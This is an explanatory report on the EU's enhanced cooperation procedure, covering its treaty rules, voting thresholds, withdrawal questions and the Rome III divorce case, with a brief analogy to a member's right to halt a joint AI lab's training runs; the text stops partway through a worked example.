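# Enhanced cooperation: how EU states proceed without a blocking minority, and what that means for a right to halt a joint AI lab

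## How one state can block the EU, and the idea of going ahead without it

Enhanced cooperation is a procedure in the treaties of the European Union (EU) that lets nine or more member states adopt EU law that binds only themselves. Governments use it when the Union as a whole cannot agree within a reasonable period. The states that stay out keep their own national rules and may join later. Groups of the EU's 27 members have started an enhanced cooperation six times since 2010, on subjects as different as divorce and a loan to Ukraine.

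The procedure is a detour, so the ordinary road comes first. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The Council, where one minister from each member government sits, votes on them. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, decides most laws together with the Council, though on several of the subjects below it has only a right to give its opinion or a yes-or-no vote. (The European Council, despite its name, is a different body: the meeting of national leaders, who set the general direction and take over quarrels that their ministers cannot settle.)

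### Where one vote is enough

The Council decides most matters by qualified majority, normally 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A government that opposes a proposal needs allies to block it, and if it finds too few, it must apply the law anyway. On certain subjects the treaties require unanimity, so any state, however small, can defeat a proposal by voting against it. This is usually what "veto" means in EU politics. An abstention does not count as a vote against, so a government can withhold its support and still let a measure through.

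Tax is the best-known of these subjects. The Commission proposed new rules on energy taxes in July 2021. More than four years later, it told the Parliament that the Council, which must be unanimous, was still discussing them (European Commission, 2026). A first plan for a digital services tax stalled in 2019 because several states opposed it, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement* (2026). When Costa, the president of the European Council, revived the idea in November 2026, it again needed the backing of all 27 states. France, Italy, Spain and Austria have meanwhile introduced their own levies.

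The EU's seven-year budget also needs every government's agreement, and this requirement can defeat a proposal even when no single state is responsible. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) reported that the leaders ended more than twelve hours of talks on 27 November without a deal, although Costa had offered to cut the Commission's plan for 2028 to 2034 from €1.76 trillion to €1.58 trillion in 2025 prices. Spain and Italy wanted more money for farming and regional development, while Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more weight on defence.

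Family law with cross-border effects is another such field, covering questions such as which country's law applies when spouses of different nationalities divorce. The choice of languages for an EU-wide patent also requires unanimity, although the Council can create the patent itself by qualified majority. *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation* (Böttner, 2022), a legal study of the procedure, mentions two less familiar cases, law against discrimination and the "flexibility clause", which lets the EU pursue its aims where the treaties give it no specific power.

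One state can also block most foreign policy decisions. Hungary has in recent years vetoed some sanctions against Russia and decisions on support for Ukraine, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in UNN's *Eight EU countries want to limit the ability to block foreign policy* (2026). By September 2026, eleven governments, including France, Germany and Spain, wanted to overcome such vetoes. Pala (2026), in *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*, describes a paper they circulated, in which they urged states to make more use of "constructive abstention", by which a government records its disagreement without blocking the rest, and to stop holding up decisions over unrelated grievances.

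Reformers settle for these appeals to self-restraint because taking a veto out of the treaties requires the agreement of every state that holds it. The treaties' "passerelle" clauses can move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without a full treaty amendment. In October 2026 the Commission again called for their use on sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxes, as Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions* reported. But using the clauses also requires unanimity, so any state that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

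### Opt-outs, separate treaties and enhanced cooperation

Governments that want to act have therefore looked for ways of doing so without the objector.

One way to get an objecting state's consent is to give it an opt-out, a standing exemption that the state negotiates, usually in a protocol attached to the treaties. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs covering justice and home affairs. Denmark also had one on defence for almost thirty years, until its voters ended it in a referendum in June 2022. A protocol is part of the treaties, so every member state has to agree to it. The reluctant state lets the others write a policy into the treaties in exchange for being exempt from it. Opt-outs suit whole fields that a country wants to avoid for the long term. They work poorly for a dispute over a single bill, because the time for bargaining over the treaties has passed by then, and because the objector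 may want the bill to fail everywhere, not just an exemption from it.

A group of states can also act outside EU law by signing a treaty among themselves. Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands did this in 1985 with the Schengen Agreement, which set out to remove the checks at their common borders. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, then had ten members, who could not agree on whether it had the power to abolish border controls, and the five chose not to wait for an answer. Later examples include the Fiscal Compact of 2012, a treaty on budget discipline that 25 states signed.

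The main attraction of a separate treaty is that the group needs nobody else's permission, but it must do without much of the EU's machinery. The European Parliament has no vote on the text, each country must ratify it, and the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice have only the roles that the treaty and EU law allow them. The signatories also cannot agree on anything that conflicts with EU law. Schengen began outside the EU framework, and the Treaty of Amsterdam later made its rules part of EU law, with special terms for Britain and Ireland. By then it had become the model for the treaty's drafters, who wanted a general way for some members to go further than others within the EU.

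Enhanced cooperation lets a group of member states go ahead when another state objects. The participating states act through the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and adopt EU law that binds only them. They first need an authorisation, on which every member state votes, including the objector. That vote is normally by qualified majority, so the objector can be outvoted.

The objecting state's position differs between the three arrangements. A state with an opt-out has agreed to what the others are doing, while a state outside a separate treaty has no say in it. A state that stays out of an enhanced cooperation has a say in whether the group may start but usually cannot prevent it, and it keeps the right to join later.

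### From Amsterdam to Lisbon

The Treaty of Amsterdam, which governments signed in 1997 and which took effect in 1999, introduced an earlier form of the procedure called "closer cooperation". It had so many safeguards that nobody used it. A majority of the member states had to take part, and any one state could veto the launch, even though the procedure was meant to get past a single state's veto.

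National leaders decided to loosen the rules before anyone had tried them, because they expected the Union to grow to 27 members and face more deadlock. According to EUR-Lex's *Enhanced cooperation*, a summary in the EU's official law database, the Treaty of Nice, which took effect in 2003, removed the veto over launching enhanced cooperation in every area except foreign policy. A state that objected could still have the matter referred to the national leaders for discussion, but the ministers could then decide by majority vote. The treaty also set the minimum number of participants at eight, whatever the size of the Union.

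That last change had no immediate effect, because the EU had 15 members at the time and a majority of 15 is eight. It mattered after enlargement. In a Union of 27, the old rule would have required 14 states, while the new one still required eight. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, raised the figure to nine, a third of today's membership. Lisbon also opened the procedure to defence, which Nice had excluded, but it kept the veto over launching enhanced cooperation in foreign policy. Enhanced cooperation therefore can't be used to get around a government that blocks sanctions, which is one reason the eleven states were asking for abstentions in September 2026.

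States first used enhanced cooperation in July 2010, more than ten years after the Amsterdam Treaty took effect. The Amsterdam veto can explain part of that delay, but not the years after 2003. Böttner's account of cases where states considered enhanced cooperation but didn't use it suggests two further reasons. Sometimes the reluctant states gave way once the others talked of going ahead, and the Union then acted as a whole. In other cases the willing states judged that a split would do more harm than good. The second reason applied to the Commission's 2008 proposal for a directive on equal treatment, which needed unanimity and did not get it. In late 2014 Italy, which was then chairing the Council, suggested enhanced cooperation as a way forward. The Council rejected the idea, partly because it wanted the protection of basic rights to be consistent across the Union.

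### The six uses

Böttner counted five cases up to 2022. The year 2026 added one and changed the standing of two others. At the end of November 2026 the list looked like this:

| Subject | Start authorised | Participating states | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applicable to cross-border divorce | July 2010 | 14 at first, now 17 | In force |
| Unitary patent | March 2011 | 25 at first; 25 now, after Italy joined and Britain left the EU | Available since June 2023, in the 18 states that have also ratified a separate court treaty |
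| Financial transaction tax | January 2013 | 11 at first, later 10 | Never adopted; the Commission withdrew its proposal in October 2026 |
| Property of international couples | June 2016 | 18 | In force |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | April 2017, automatically | 20 at first, now 25 | At work since June 2021; ordinary EU law since August 2026 |
| €90 billion loan to Ukraine | January 2026 | 24 | Regulation adopted in February 2026 |

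Four of the six are thus still running as enhanced cooperations. The prosecutor's office no longer counts as one. When Hungary joined on 2 August 2026, only Denmark and Ireland, which have treaty opt-outs, remained outside. The regulation that created the office therefore became ordinary EU law, which any country that joins the Union in future will have to accept, according to eucrim (2026), a journal of European criminal law. Baert's briefing for the European Parliament, *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, traces how talks on the transaction tax stalled because the participating states never reached the unanimity it required among them.

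Unlike the tax, the property rules went through quietly. They settle which country's courts and law deal with the belongings of married couples or registered partners whose lives span several states. The Council authorised the group on 9 June 2016, and the participating states adopted both regulations, one for marriages and one for partnerships, on 24 June. The tax had its authorisation for more than thirteen years and produced no law, so authorisation is little guide to whether a group will finish.

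Other lists are longer. Some include Schengen, which the Amsterdam Treaty brought into EU law as a closer cooperation, but the treaty itself authorised it, so no group of states had to ask for permission. Some add Permanent Structured Cooperation, which began in 2017 as a standing arrangement for joint defence projects. Böttner treats it as a similar instrument with its own rules, so the table leaves it out.

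There may soon be a seventh case. Semafor's *EU looks to advance 'two-speed Europe' to strengthen bloc* (2026) reports that in February 2026 France, Germany and Italy backed letting smaller groups of countries sign up to particular initiatives. The most likely candidate is the "28th regime", a single set of company rules for firms operating across the EU. According to Report's *Европа готова согласиться на "углубленное сотрудничество"* (2026), Costa said he aimed to bring all 27 governments along and avoid enhanced cooperation, but named it as a fallback if they could not agree. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, pointed out at the same press conference that it would take only nine states. The Commission then promised in October to review its stalled proposals to see where the procedure could end a deadlock.

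### The question for a joint AI lab

The same problem would arise in a joint AI lab, a proposed organisation in which several governments together develop the most capable AI systems. Its founders might give each member, or some minority of members, a halt right, which is the power to stop a training run (the long computation in which an AI system learns) or the finished system's deployment. A halt right held by a single member works like a veto under unanimity only if the other members may not continue without the objector. If they may, the refusal takes one government out of the project and the system gets built anyway. A state outside the divorce rules can accept that outcome, because its courts still apply its own law. A government that called a halt because it thought the system dangerous would be much worse off, since staying out of the project would not protect it from the danger.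 This is only an analogy, because enhanced cooperation makes laws and none of its six uses has involved running a laboratory. But the EU has spent more than 25 years working out when a group may proceed without a member that refuses, and on what terms, and anyone drafting a halt right would have to settle the same two points.

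## The rules: getting permission, voting, paying, joining and leaving

The EU's two main treaties set out when a group of states may go ahead and on what terms. Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) states the principle, and Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EUR-Lex) give the detailed rules. Gerards and Wessels (2019), in *Enhancing ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, divide the procedure into two stages. First, the whole Council decides whether a group may start. Then the participating states write the law that will bind them.

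### Asking for permission

Every enhanced cooperation begins as a stalled proposal for the whole Union. Gerards and Wessels stress that nobody can launch one from scratch, not even the national leaders in the European Council. The states that still want the measure write to the Commission, setting out the scope and objectives of the cooperation they propose.

Because of the nine-state minimum, the largest countries cannot use the procedure on their own. Philippart, in *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, gives the example of the "E6", a recent grouping of six large member states. They account for more than 70% of the EU's population and economic output but would still need three smaller states to join them.

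The Commission can then propose an authorisation or decline to do so. The treaties set no deadline for its answer. If it declines, it must tell the states why, and they have no other route to the Council except the accelerated one available in some criminal-law matters. Philippart, who works for the Commission, describes its task at this stage as checking that the request serves the general interest of the Union.

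If the Commission makes a proposal, the Parliament then votes to accept or refuse the authorisation, which it cannot amend. Acceptance needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so absent members do not count against it. A refusal stops the authorisation.

The Parliament would like to be able to start an enhanced cooperation as well as stop one. According to a resolution summarised by Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's files, members argued that the Parliament could start one once a Commission proposal had gone through two consecutive six-month Council presidencies without agreement. They based this claim on the Parliament's existing right to ask the Commission for proposals. Gerards and Wessels also want the Parliament to have a right of initiative, but they think it would require a treaty change.

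The Council votes last, and its decision names the participating states and the subject on which they may legislate. The *Council Decision* of January 2013 on the financial transaction tax, for example, lists the states in its first article. That list became important later, when one of them wanted to leave.

Foreign policy has a separate procedure. The group sends its request to the Council, and the Commission and the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, each give an opinion. The Parliament is only informed of the request. The Council then decides unanimously, since the Lisbon Treaty kept the veto in this area.

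Estimates of how long enhanced cooperation takes differ because researchers start counting at different points. Gerards and Wessels found that the four cases completed by 2019 took between four and twelve years from the first proposal to the final law. Philippart looks only at the launch of the enhanced cooperation, which has sometimes taken just two months. Both can be right, since most of the time Gerards and Wessels counted was spent trying to get every state to agree.

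### What a group may legislate on

The Council may authorise a group of states to proceed only as a last resort, when the Union as a whole cannot reach the same aims within a "reasonable period". The treaties do not define that period. Böttner reads the condition as requiring at least a Commission proposal and a serious attempt at compromise in the Council, but not a formal vote.

Some lawyers have argued for a narrower reading, under which states may use the procedure only if they disagree about whether the EU should act at all, not if they agree to act but disagree about the content. Böttner rejects this, arguing that the wording makes no such distinction and that the narrower reading would force the willing states to either drop the project or weaken it until everyone accepted it. The Court of Justice also took a broad view when it ruled on the patent.

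The same condition limits how much a group can ask for. States can show that they have failed to agree on something only if they have discussed it, and they discuss particular bills. Böttner concludes that the Council cannot hand a whole policy area to a group and can authorise only measures whose scope and content it can foresee to some degree.

The group must also stay within the EU's powers. It may not act where the Union has exclusive competence, such as customs duties and trade policy towards non-EU countries, because member states have given up the power to make their own laws there. It also may not act where the EU has no power. Otherwise, a subgroup could build a second, closer Union without asking the other states, even though giving the EU a new power requires a treaty amendment that every state must approve.

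Article 20 also requires that the cooperation advance the Union's objectives, protect its interests and "reinforce its integration process". In practice this test has been easy to pass. According to Böttner, the institutions largely compare the group's law with having no common law at all, and some shared rules nearly always look better than none. He worries that such a lenient test could damage the Union's unity if groups used the procedure often. The requirement does, however, prevent participating states from using enhanced cooperation to release themselves from EU law that already binds them.

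The conditions on trade and competition are harder to assess. Under Article 326 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), enhanced cooperation may not undermine the internal market or the cohesion between the EU's regions, create a barrier to trade between member states, or distort competition between them. Gerards and Wessels consider this the strictest limit on content. A business rule that applies in only some states creates different conditions on either side of a border, and the participating states must explain why that does no harm. Gerards and Wessels noted that three of the four completed cases concerned justice and home affairs, where this problem hardly arises. The fourth was the patent, which two states challenged in court.

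Philippart, writing in 2026, thinks the limits leave more room for enhanced cooperation. The Court has rejected the strictest readings of them, and he argues that a partial rule can make the market less fragmented. If one common rule replaces the national rules of 20 states, a company that trades across Europe benefits because it faces eight sets of rules instead of 27. Having fewer sets of rules does not settle whether firms inside the group gain an unfair advantage over firms outside it, which is what the wording on competition is about. The company-law regime that EU leaders discussed in 2026 would raise this question if only some states adopted it.

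Article 327 imposes duties on both the group and the outsiders. The group must respect the outsiders' powers, rights and obligations. In the decision on the transaction tax, the Council noted that outsiders could keep or introduce such a tax, and that the participating states could tax a transaction only if it had an appropriate connection with them. In return, the outsiders may not impede the group in carrying out its law. This duty has not stopped outsiders from suing. Spain and Italy challenged the patent, and Britain challenged the transaction tax.

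### Counting the votes for an authorisation

An authorisation requires a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the 27 states (so 15 or more) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

No single state can prevent such a majority. Germany, the largest member state, has less than a fifth of the population, so the other 26 states represent about 80% without it. The decision needs the votes of at least 15 states, so it can pass when 12 withhold their votes, if the other 15 are populous enough, but it fails when 13 do, whatever the population of the rest. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because this rule, unlike unanimity, counts only the votes in favour.

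A smaller number of states can block a decision by withholding their votes if they have more than 35% of the EU's people, because the others then cannot reach 65%. At least four states must do so, which prevents three big countries from stopping the rest. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but they would lose if the other 24 states voted in favour. They could block if a fourth state joined them, even one as small as Malta.

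A group of nine therefore cannot authorise itself. It needs at least six more votes, from states that do not mean to take part. The E6 and three smaller partners would easily meet the population requirement and would still need those six outsiders. With 15 participating states that represent 65% of the population, the group no longer depends on anyone else. With 24 it cannot lose if it votes together, since three outsiders are too few to form a blocking minority, whichever three they are. (These numbers do not apply to the first three authorisations, between 2010 and 2013, when the Council still used an older system of weighted votes.)

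A state that opposes a tax bill can defeat it alone. But if the others then ask for permission to go ahead without that state, it needs the support of either twelve more states or a few large ones to stop them. Many governments that dislike a measure will not help block the group, since the group's law would not apply to them.

### Voting inside the group

Once the Council has given its permission, only the participating states vote on the law. Ministers from the other states may attend and speak. According to Böttner, this is meant to let outsiders raise concerns, which might make it easier for them to join later, and to make the group less likely to diverge from the rest of the Union. Countries that join the EU in future must accept ordinary EU law but do not have to accept the group's law.

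Under enhanced cooperation, only the participating states vote, but the voting rule stays the same. If the treaties require a qualified majority for a subject, the group decides by qualified majority, with the same percentages applied to its own members and their combined population. A smaller group therefore needs fewer states to reach a decision.

| Who votes | States needed in favour | Number of states that can always block by withholding their votes | Population needed |
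|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 states | 15 | 13 | 65% of the EU's |
| A group of 24 | 14 | 11 | 65% of the group's |
| A group of 9 | 5 | 5 | 65% of the group's |

In a group of nine, five states can make law for all nine if they are populous enough. Fewer than five can block if they hold more than 35% of the group's population, but the minimum number needed, no longer fixed at four, is the smallest number of participating states that together exceed 35%, plus one. If one state has 40% of the group's people, it exceeds the limit alone but still needs another state to block, even though the other eight have only 60% of the population.

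Where the treaties require unanimity, the participating states must agree unanimously too. Article 330 counts only their votes, so states outside the group lose their veto but each participating state keeps its own. If nine states cooperate on a tax, any one of them can still block it.

Article 333 lets the participating states decide unanimously to take later decisions by qualified majority. They can also move from a special legislative procedure, in which the Parliament has a limited role, to the ordinary one, in which the Parliament and the Council adopt laws jointly. The Council must consult the Parliament before this second change. Neither change is possible for decisions with military or defence implications.

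This is the group's own passerelle clause. It is easier to use than the Union's general one, under which all 27 governments and a majority of the European Parliament's members must agree and any national parliament can object within six months. Under Article 333, only the participating governments need to agree. That is still a lot to ask, because each gives up its veto before knowing what the others will want to adopt. According to Gerards and Wessels, Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled that the German government may agree to the switch only if both chambers of the national parliament approve.

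The best time to switch is probably at the start, before the states begin arguing over details. A declaration attached to the treaties allows them to say in their original request that they intend to switch. The European Parliament has urged them to switch straight after the authorisation, to avoid new blockages inside the group. In February 2017 it said it would refuse its consent to any new enhanced cooperation unless the participating states committed to using Article 333.

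The Parliament then had little chance to act on this threat. Two months later, the states setting up the prosecutor's office took the accelerated route, which gives the Parliament no vote on permission, and the next authorisation came only in 2026. By 2023 no group of states had used Article 333.

### Who pays

The participating states pay the costs of running their cooperation, except for the EU institutions' administrative costs, such as staff time. The ordinary EU budget covers those, so member states that have not joined still contribute a little.

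Under Article 332, the Council can decide to share the remaining costs among all member states, but only after consulting the Parliament and only if every Council member agrees. States outside the group vote on this question too, so any of them can block the decision. The clause hardly matters for rules on which country's divorce law applies, because governments spend very little to carry them out. It matters much more if a group wants to set up an office or borrow money, since the group has to assume that it will bear the cost alone.

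### Joining later

The Commission and the participating states must encourage as many other states as possible to take part. A state can join when the group is being set up if it meets any conditions set in the Council's authorisation. It can also join at any later time, but it must then accept the laws the group has already adopted.

A state that wants to join an existing group notifies the Council and the Commission. The Commission has four months to confirm that the state may take part, and it can set transitional rules for applying the group's existing laws. If it finds that the state does not meet the conditions, it must explain what is missing and set a date to reconsider the request. If the Commission refuses again, the state can take the matter to the Council, where only the participating states vote. They have no vote on a newcomer before this stage.

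Foreign policy is again the exception. There the Council decides on each newcomer after consulting the High Representative, and the participating states must be unanimous, so any one of them can keep another country out.

Conditions of entry could in theory turn an open group into a closed one. Böttner argues that they must be objective and that any member state must be able to meet them. The participating states do not control the conditions alone, because all member states vote on the authorisation that contains them. Böttner found no examples of such conditions in the existing cases, but suggests economic indicators could serve.

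Some scholars have asked whether other member states could keep a government that violates the EU's basic values out of an enhanced cooperation by making respect for the rule of law a condition of joining. Böttner doubts they could. Nobody has worked out how to apply such a condition, and it might not be lawful, because the treaties already have a separate procedure for breaches of those values.

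He would prefer a condition that ties related projects together. The Council could have required every state in the group on couples' property to join the divorce rules too, but it did not. One group has 17 states and the other 18, but only 12 states are in both. The other 11 apply one set of rules without the other, although the two often concern the same marriage.

The greater obstacle for a latecomer is usually the content of the law. The Court has accepted that the participating states may adopt the very rules that made the others stay out. A state that joins later must accept those rules as they are, even though it could take part in the negotiations but not vote. Böttner calls this a "late-mover disadvantage", though he notes that even some states that had strongly resisted a measure eventually joined.

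### Leaving

The treaties set out how to join an enhanced cooperation but contain no procedure for leaving one. The omission is odd, because Article 46 of the Treaty on European Union lets a state leave Permanent Structured Cooperation in defence by notifying the Council.

A state can drop out before the Council authorises the cooperation, as Greece did from the divorce law project in 2010. Lawyers disagree about whether it can still leave after the authorisation but before the group has adopted its law.

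The question of withdrawal first came up in 2011, over the patent. The Council's Legal Service, its in-house lawyers, advised that a state could withdraw until the group adopted a substantive act. Britain was then a participating state, and its parliament's European Scrutiny Committee examined the question in its *39th Report* (2011). Clifford Chance's *The EU FTT* (2015), a law firm's briefing on the transaction tax, recounts the exchange. The committee thought that if withdrawal were meant to be allowed, the treaties would provide for it expressly. The Council's secretariat disagreed, replying that nothing in the rules "imports a sense of compulsion" into an authorisation. No state left the group at that stage, so the question stayed open.

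Estonia reopened the question of leaving in December 2015, when it no longer wanted to take part in the transaction tax. According to Agence Europe's *FTT* (2015), a Brussels news service report, Estonia calculated that it would collect only about 20% of the potential revenue under one version of the plan. It wanted to leave without harming the other ten states but did not know whether it could. If it left officially, the ten might have to start again with a new request and a new authorisation. If it formally stayed, the tax might bind it, and the ten would need its vote, because tax requires unanimity inside the group.

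Clifford Chance doubted that Estonia could leave, for four reasons. The treaties have detailed rules on joining, so the lack of any on leaving is striking. Enhanced cooperation can be seen as the normal legislative process applied to fewer states, and no state can withdraw from that process. The Council and the Parliament gave their permission knowing who would take part, and might have decided differently about a tax without, say, France and Germany. Finally, the permission covered eleven named states, and it was not clear that it would still apply to ten.

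The objection about France and Germany is serious. A transaction tax without the largest economies would be a different project from the one the Council and the Parliament approved, and a free right to leave would let the group change like this without giving either institution a say. The argument from the list of names is weaker. The Council does not have to pass a new authorisation when a state joins later, so the original list was never meant to be final.

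A court could strike down a law that the ten adopted without the power to do so. Another government could bring a case quickly, perhaps before the tax took effect. The firm estimated that a taxpayer's challenge would take at least four years, and the ten states might then have to refund tens of billions of euros. It advised asking for a new authorisation without Estonia. It suspected that the ten were reluctant because they disagreed about the tax, and if fewer than nine signed up again, the group would be too small to authorise.

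The Legal Service returned to the question in the Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2016), dated 10 February, which describes the situation as "unprecedented". The Council withheld the legal reasoning when it released the document in 2019, but Agence Europe's *Dijsselbloem* (2016) had already quoted the conclusions. Under these conclusions, a state can withdraw simply by notifying the Council and the Commission, in writing or in a statement at a Council meeting. The authorisation does not have to change, and no institution has to approve the withdrawal. The other states may still adopt their law if at least nine remain.

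The politicians were less sure that leaving was so simple. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the Dutch finance minister then chairing the Council of finance ministers, told the Parliament on 18 February that there was a formal procedure for leaving and that a departure could damage the cooperation. As far as he knew, none of the eleven had left. Estonia's minister had announced in December that he could not support the tax as it stood, but Agence Europe's *Estonia finalises exit from enhanced cooperation on FTT* (2016) reported that the Legal Service did not consider this enough to leave the group. Presumably this is because a state can oppose a draft and still remain in the group.

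Estonia formally withdrew by letter to the Council on 16 March 2016, according to Agence Europe's *Estonia formally withdraws from enhanced cooperation on FTT* (2016). The other ten continued their talks without a new authorisation. Practice has therefore followed the Legal Service's opinion, but that opinion is only advice. No court has had to rule on the point because the ten never adopted a tax that anyone could challenge.

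Whether a participating state can leave affects how much power it has over the others. If it cannot, a government that changes its mind about a tax can hold up the whole group with its veto, and the group cannot remove that veto by letting the state go. If it can, it loses its veto when it leaves and the others carry on, unless the group has only nine members, in which case one departure ends it. The transaction tax group had ten members after Estonia left, so it could lose one more and still continue.

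An easy exit can also make states more willing to join. An Estonian source told Agence Europe in 2015 that if leaving proved difficult, Estonia would think twice before joining a similar project on corporate tax.

Leaving is much harder once the group has adopted its law. In 2011 the Legal Service defended a state's withdrawal only until the group adopted a substantive act. After that, the law binds the state like any other EU law that applies to it. The state can try to persuade the group to amend or repeal the law, but the treaties give it no way to withdraw from the group on its own. Britain got out of the patent group by leaving the EU.

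## Divorce law: the first use, after Sweden's objection

The first states allowed to use enhanced cooperation wanted common rules on which country's law governs a cross-border divorce. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2006), which assessed the plan's likely effects, estimated that about 170,000 of the 875,000 divorces in the EU each year were international, usually because at least one spouse was a foreigner in the country where they divorced. The figure is rough because the Commission extrapolated it from nine countries' statistics. EUbusiness, a news site, later put the number of international divorces in 2007 at 140,000.

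### The race to file first

A couple with ties to several countries can often divorce in more than one of them. The EU's Brussels II regulation lists seven grounds on which a court may hear a divorce, most based on where the spouses live or used to live. No ground ranks above the others. If the spouses file in different countries, the court that received the first application keeps the case and the other must dismiss the second. Every member state except Denmark applies these rules and must recognise the resulting divorces.

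Brussels II settles which court hears a divorce case, but not which country's law that court applies. In 2006 each state still had its own rules for this. Most courts applied the law most closely connected to the couple, based on nationality or residence, and this could be a foreign law. Courts in other states, including Sweden, always applied their own law. The choice mattered because divorce laws differed widely. Swedish law required no grounds for divorce, other countries required proof of a period of separation, and Malta did not allow divorce at all.

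The spouse who filed first could therefore pick the court and, through it, the law. Lawyers call this the "rush to court". According to the Commission's assessment, people did it to get a quicker divorce or better terms on maintenance and property. Spouses who could not afford a lawyer to find out which court would suit them best often lost out. The rush also left no time for mediation, since a spouse who waited to talk risked the other filing first.

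### Sweden's refusal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 2201/2003* (2006), issued in July of that year, would have replaced 24 national sets of rules with one. Couples could choose among a few laws to which they had a close connection. If they chose none, every court would find the applicable law by applying the same criteria in the same order, so filing first would matter much less. The proposal would also have amended Brussels II so that couples could agree on a court and those living outside the EU could more easily find one.

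Denmark's opt-out kept it out of the talks, and Britain and Ireland chose not to take part. Each of the other 24 states had a veto.

Common rules would sometimes require Swedish courts to apply foreign divorce law. In April 2007, Sweden feared that this would include restrictive laws, such as those based on Islamic law, according to a news report in European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs. Officials answered that the proposal had a "public order clause", which would let judges refuse to apply such laws. They also suggested compromises to make the use of foreign law even rarer. But according to another report in the database, the Swedish parliament did not want the government to accept anything that might endanger the use of Swedish law, and Sweden saw no need for EU rules on the subject at all. Better exceptions were therefore unlikely to win Sweden over.

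Beatrice Ask, Sweden's justice minister, repeated the refusal at a meeting in Slovenia in January 2008. "In Sweden, we always apply Swedish law on divorce," she told reporters, adding that the right to divorce was fundamental to gender equality. Franco Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, said it was strange to believe that another democratic member state offered less protection. *Sweden blocks EU move over divorce law*, a Reuters report published in Dawn, includes both remarks. Frattini's reply answered only part of the objection, since the proposed rules could also lead a court to apply the law of a country outside the EU.

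The Commission had predicted that judges would apply their own law in the large majority of cases, because the first criterion was the country where the couple lived, which would usually also be the country of the court. That makes Sweden's fear look exaggerated. But in the same assessment, the Commission expected the change to cost more in states whose courts had never applied foreign divorce law, because their judges would need training.

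Finland, the Netherlands and Malta had doubts too, but only Sweden opposed the plan completely. Most of the other governments could agree on a text. In June 2008 the Council concluded that "insurmountable difficulties" made unanimity impossible, then and in the foreseeable future. This conclusion met the requirement that enhanced cooperation be a last resort.

### From eight requests to a regulation

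Greece, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg, Hungary, Austria, Romania and Slovenia wrote to the Commission on 28 July 2008 to request enhanced cooperation. At the time, eight states were still enough to proceed. Bulgaria sent the same request in August, and France followed in January 2009.

At the meeting in Slovenia, Frattini had ruled out enhanced cooperation on divorce. Peers (2010), in *Divorce, European Style*, a legal analysis of the case, notes that the Commission gave no formal response for nearly two years. In the meantime, the Lisbon Treaty raised the minimum number of participating states to nine. Peers thinks the arrival of a new justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, in February 2010 probably did more than the treaty to revive the project.

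Greece withdrew its request on 3 March 2010. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 12 July 2010 authorising enhanced cooperation* (2010) gives the date but no reason. The withdrawal left nine states, exactly the new minimum.

Three weeks later the Commission proposed both the authorisation and a new draft of the law, and the danger passed. Germany, Belgium, Latvia and Malta joined in April and May. Portugal joined on 4 June, at the meeting where ministers agreed to let the group start. The Parliament consented on 16 June, and the Council formally adopted the authorisation for 14 states on 12 July.

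According to Peers, Sweden abstained rather than voting against, as did Denmark and Poland, and the ten other states that were staying out voted in favour. Finland, one of the ten, regretted that the Council had not found a solution for everyone in a field so close to national values, but preferred enhanced cooperation to a treaty outside the EU. The 14 participating states included eight of the 15 that had belonged to the EU before 2004 and six of the 12 that had joined since, so the split was not between old and new members.

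The participating states adopted Regulation 1259/2010, usually called "Rome III", on 20 December 2010, less than nine months after the Commission's proposal. It has applied since 21 June 2012. Lithuania, Greece and Estonia joined later, bringing the group to its present 17. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 January 2014 confirming the participation of Greece* (2014) admitted Greece, which had earlier abandoned the project.

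The rules for deciding which country's law applies to a divorce had barely changed since 2008, but the Commission left out the planned amendments on which court hears a case. Those amendments would have changed Brussels II, which bound 26 states, and the 14 states in the group could not rewrite it for the rest. The first court to receive an application therefore still keeps the case.

### How a court finds the law

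Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010), a court first checks whether the spouses have chosen a law. They may choose the law of:

- the country where they both live when they make the agreement;
- the country where they last lived together, if one of them still lives there;
- the country of which either of them is a citizen;
- the country whose court hears the case.

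The spouses must put the agreement in writing, date it and sign it, normally before either of them files for divorce. Some countries require more, such as putting it in a marriage contract.

If they have made no choice, the court goes down a ladder of "connecting factors" and stops at the first one that fits:

1. the law of the country where both spouses live when one of them files;
2. the law of the country where they last lived together, if that ended no more than a year earlier and one of them still lives there;
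3. the law of the country of which both are citizens;
4. the court's own law.

The applicable law can be that of any country, including an EU state outside the cooperation or a non-EU state. But the court uses its own law instead if the foreign law does not allow divorce or gives one spouse less access to it because of their sex. It can also refuse to apply a foreign provision that is "manifestly incompatible" with its country's public policy.

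These safeguards address much of Sweden's stated fears about religious law, but not its whole objection. A law that makes husband and wife wait equally long for a divorce does not discriminate between them, and a court would need strong grounds to reject it as contrary to public policy, so a Swedish judge might well have had to apply it. Under another exception, courts in a participating state whose own law has no divorce need not grant one. Malta could therefore join in 2010 while it still did not allow divorce.

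### One couple, two courts

Suppose an Italian man and his Swedish wife live in Milan. They separate, and she moves back to Stockholm while he stays. Eight months later they both want a divorce, but they have never signed an agreement on which country's law would govern it. Italian law, unlike Swedish law, normally requires a period of legal separation first.

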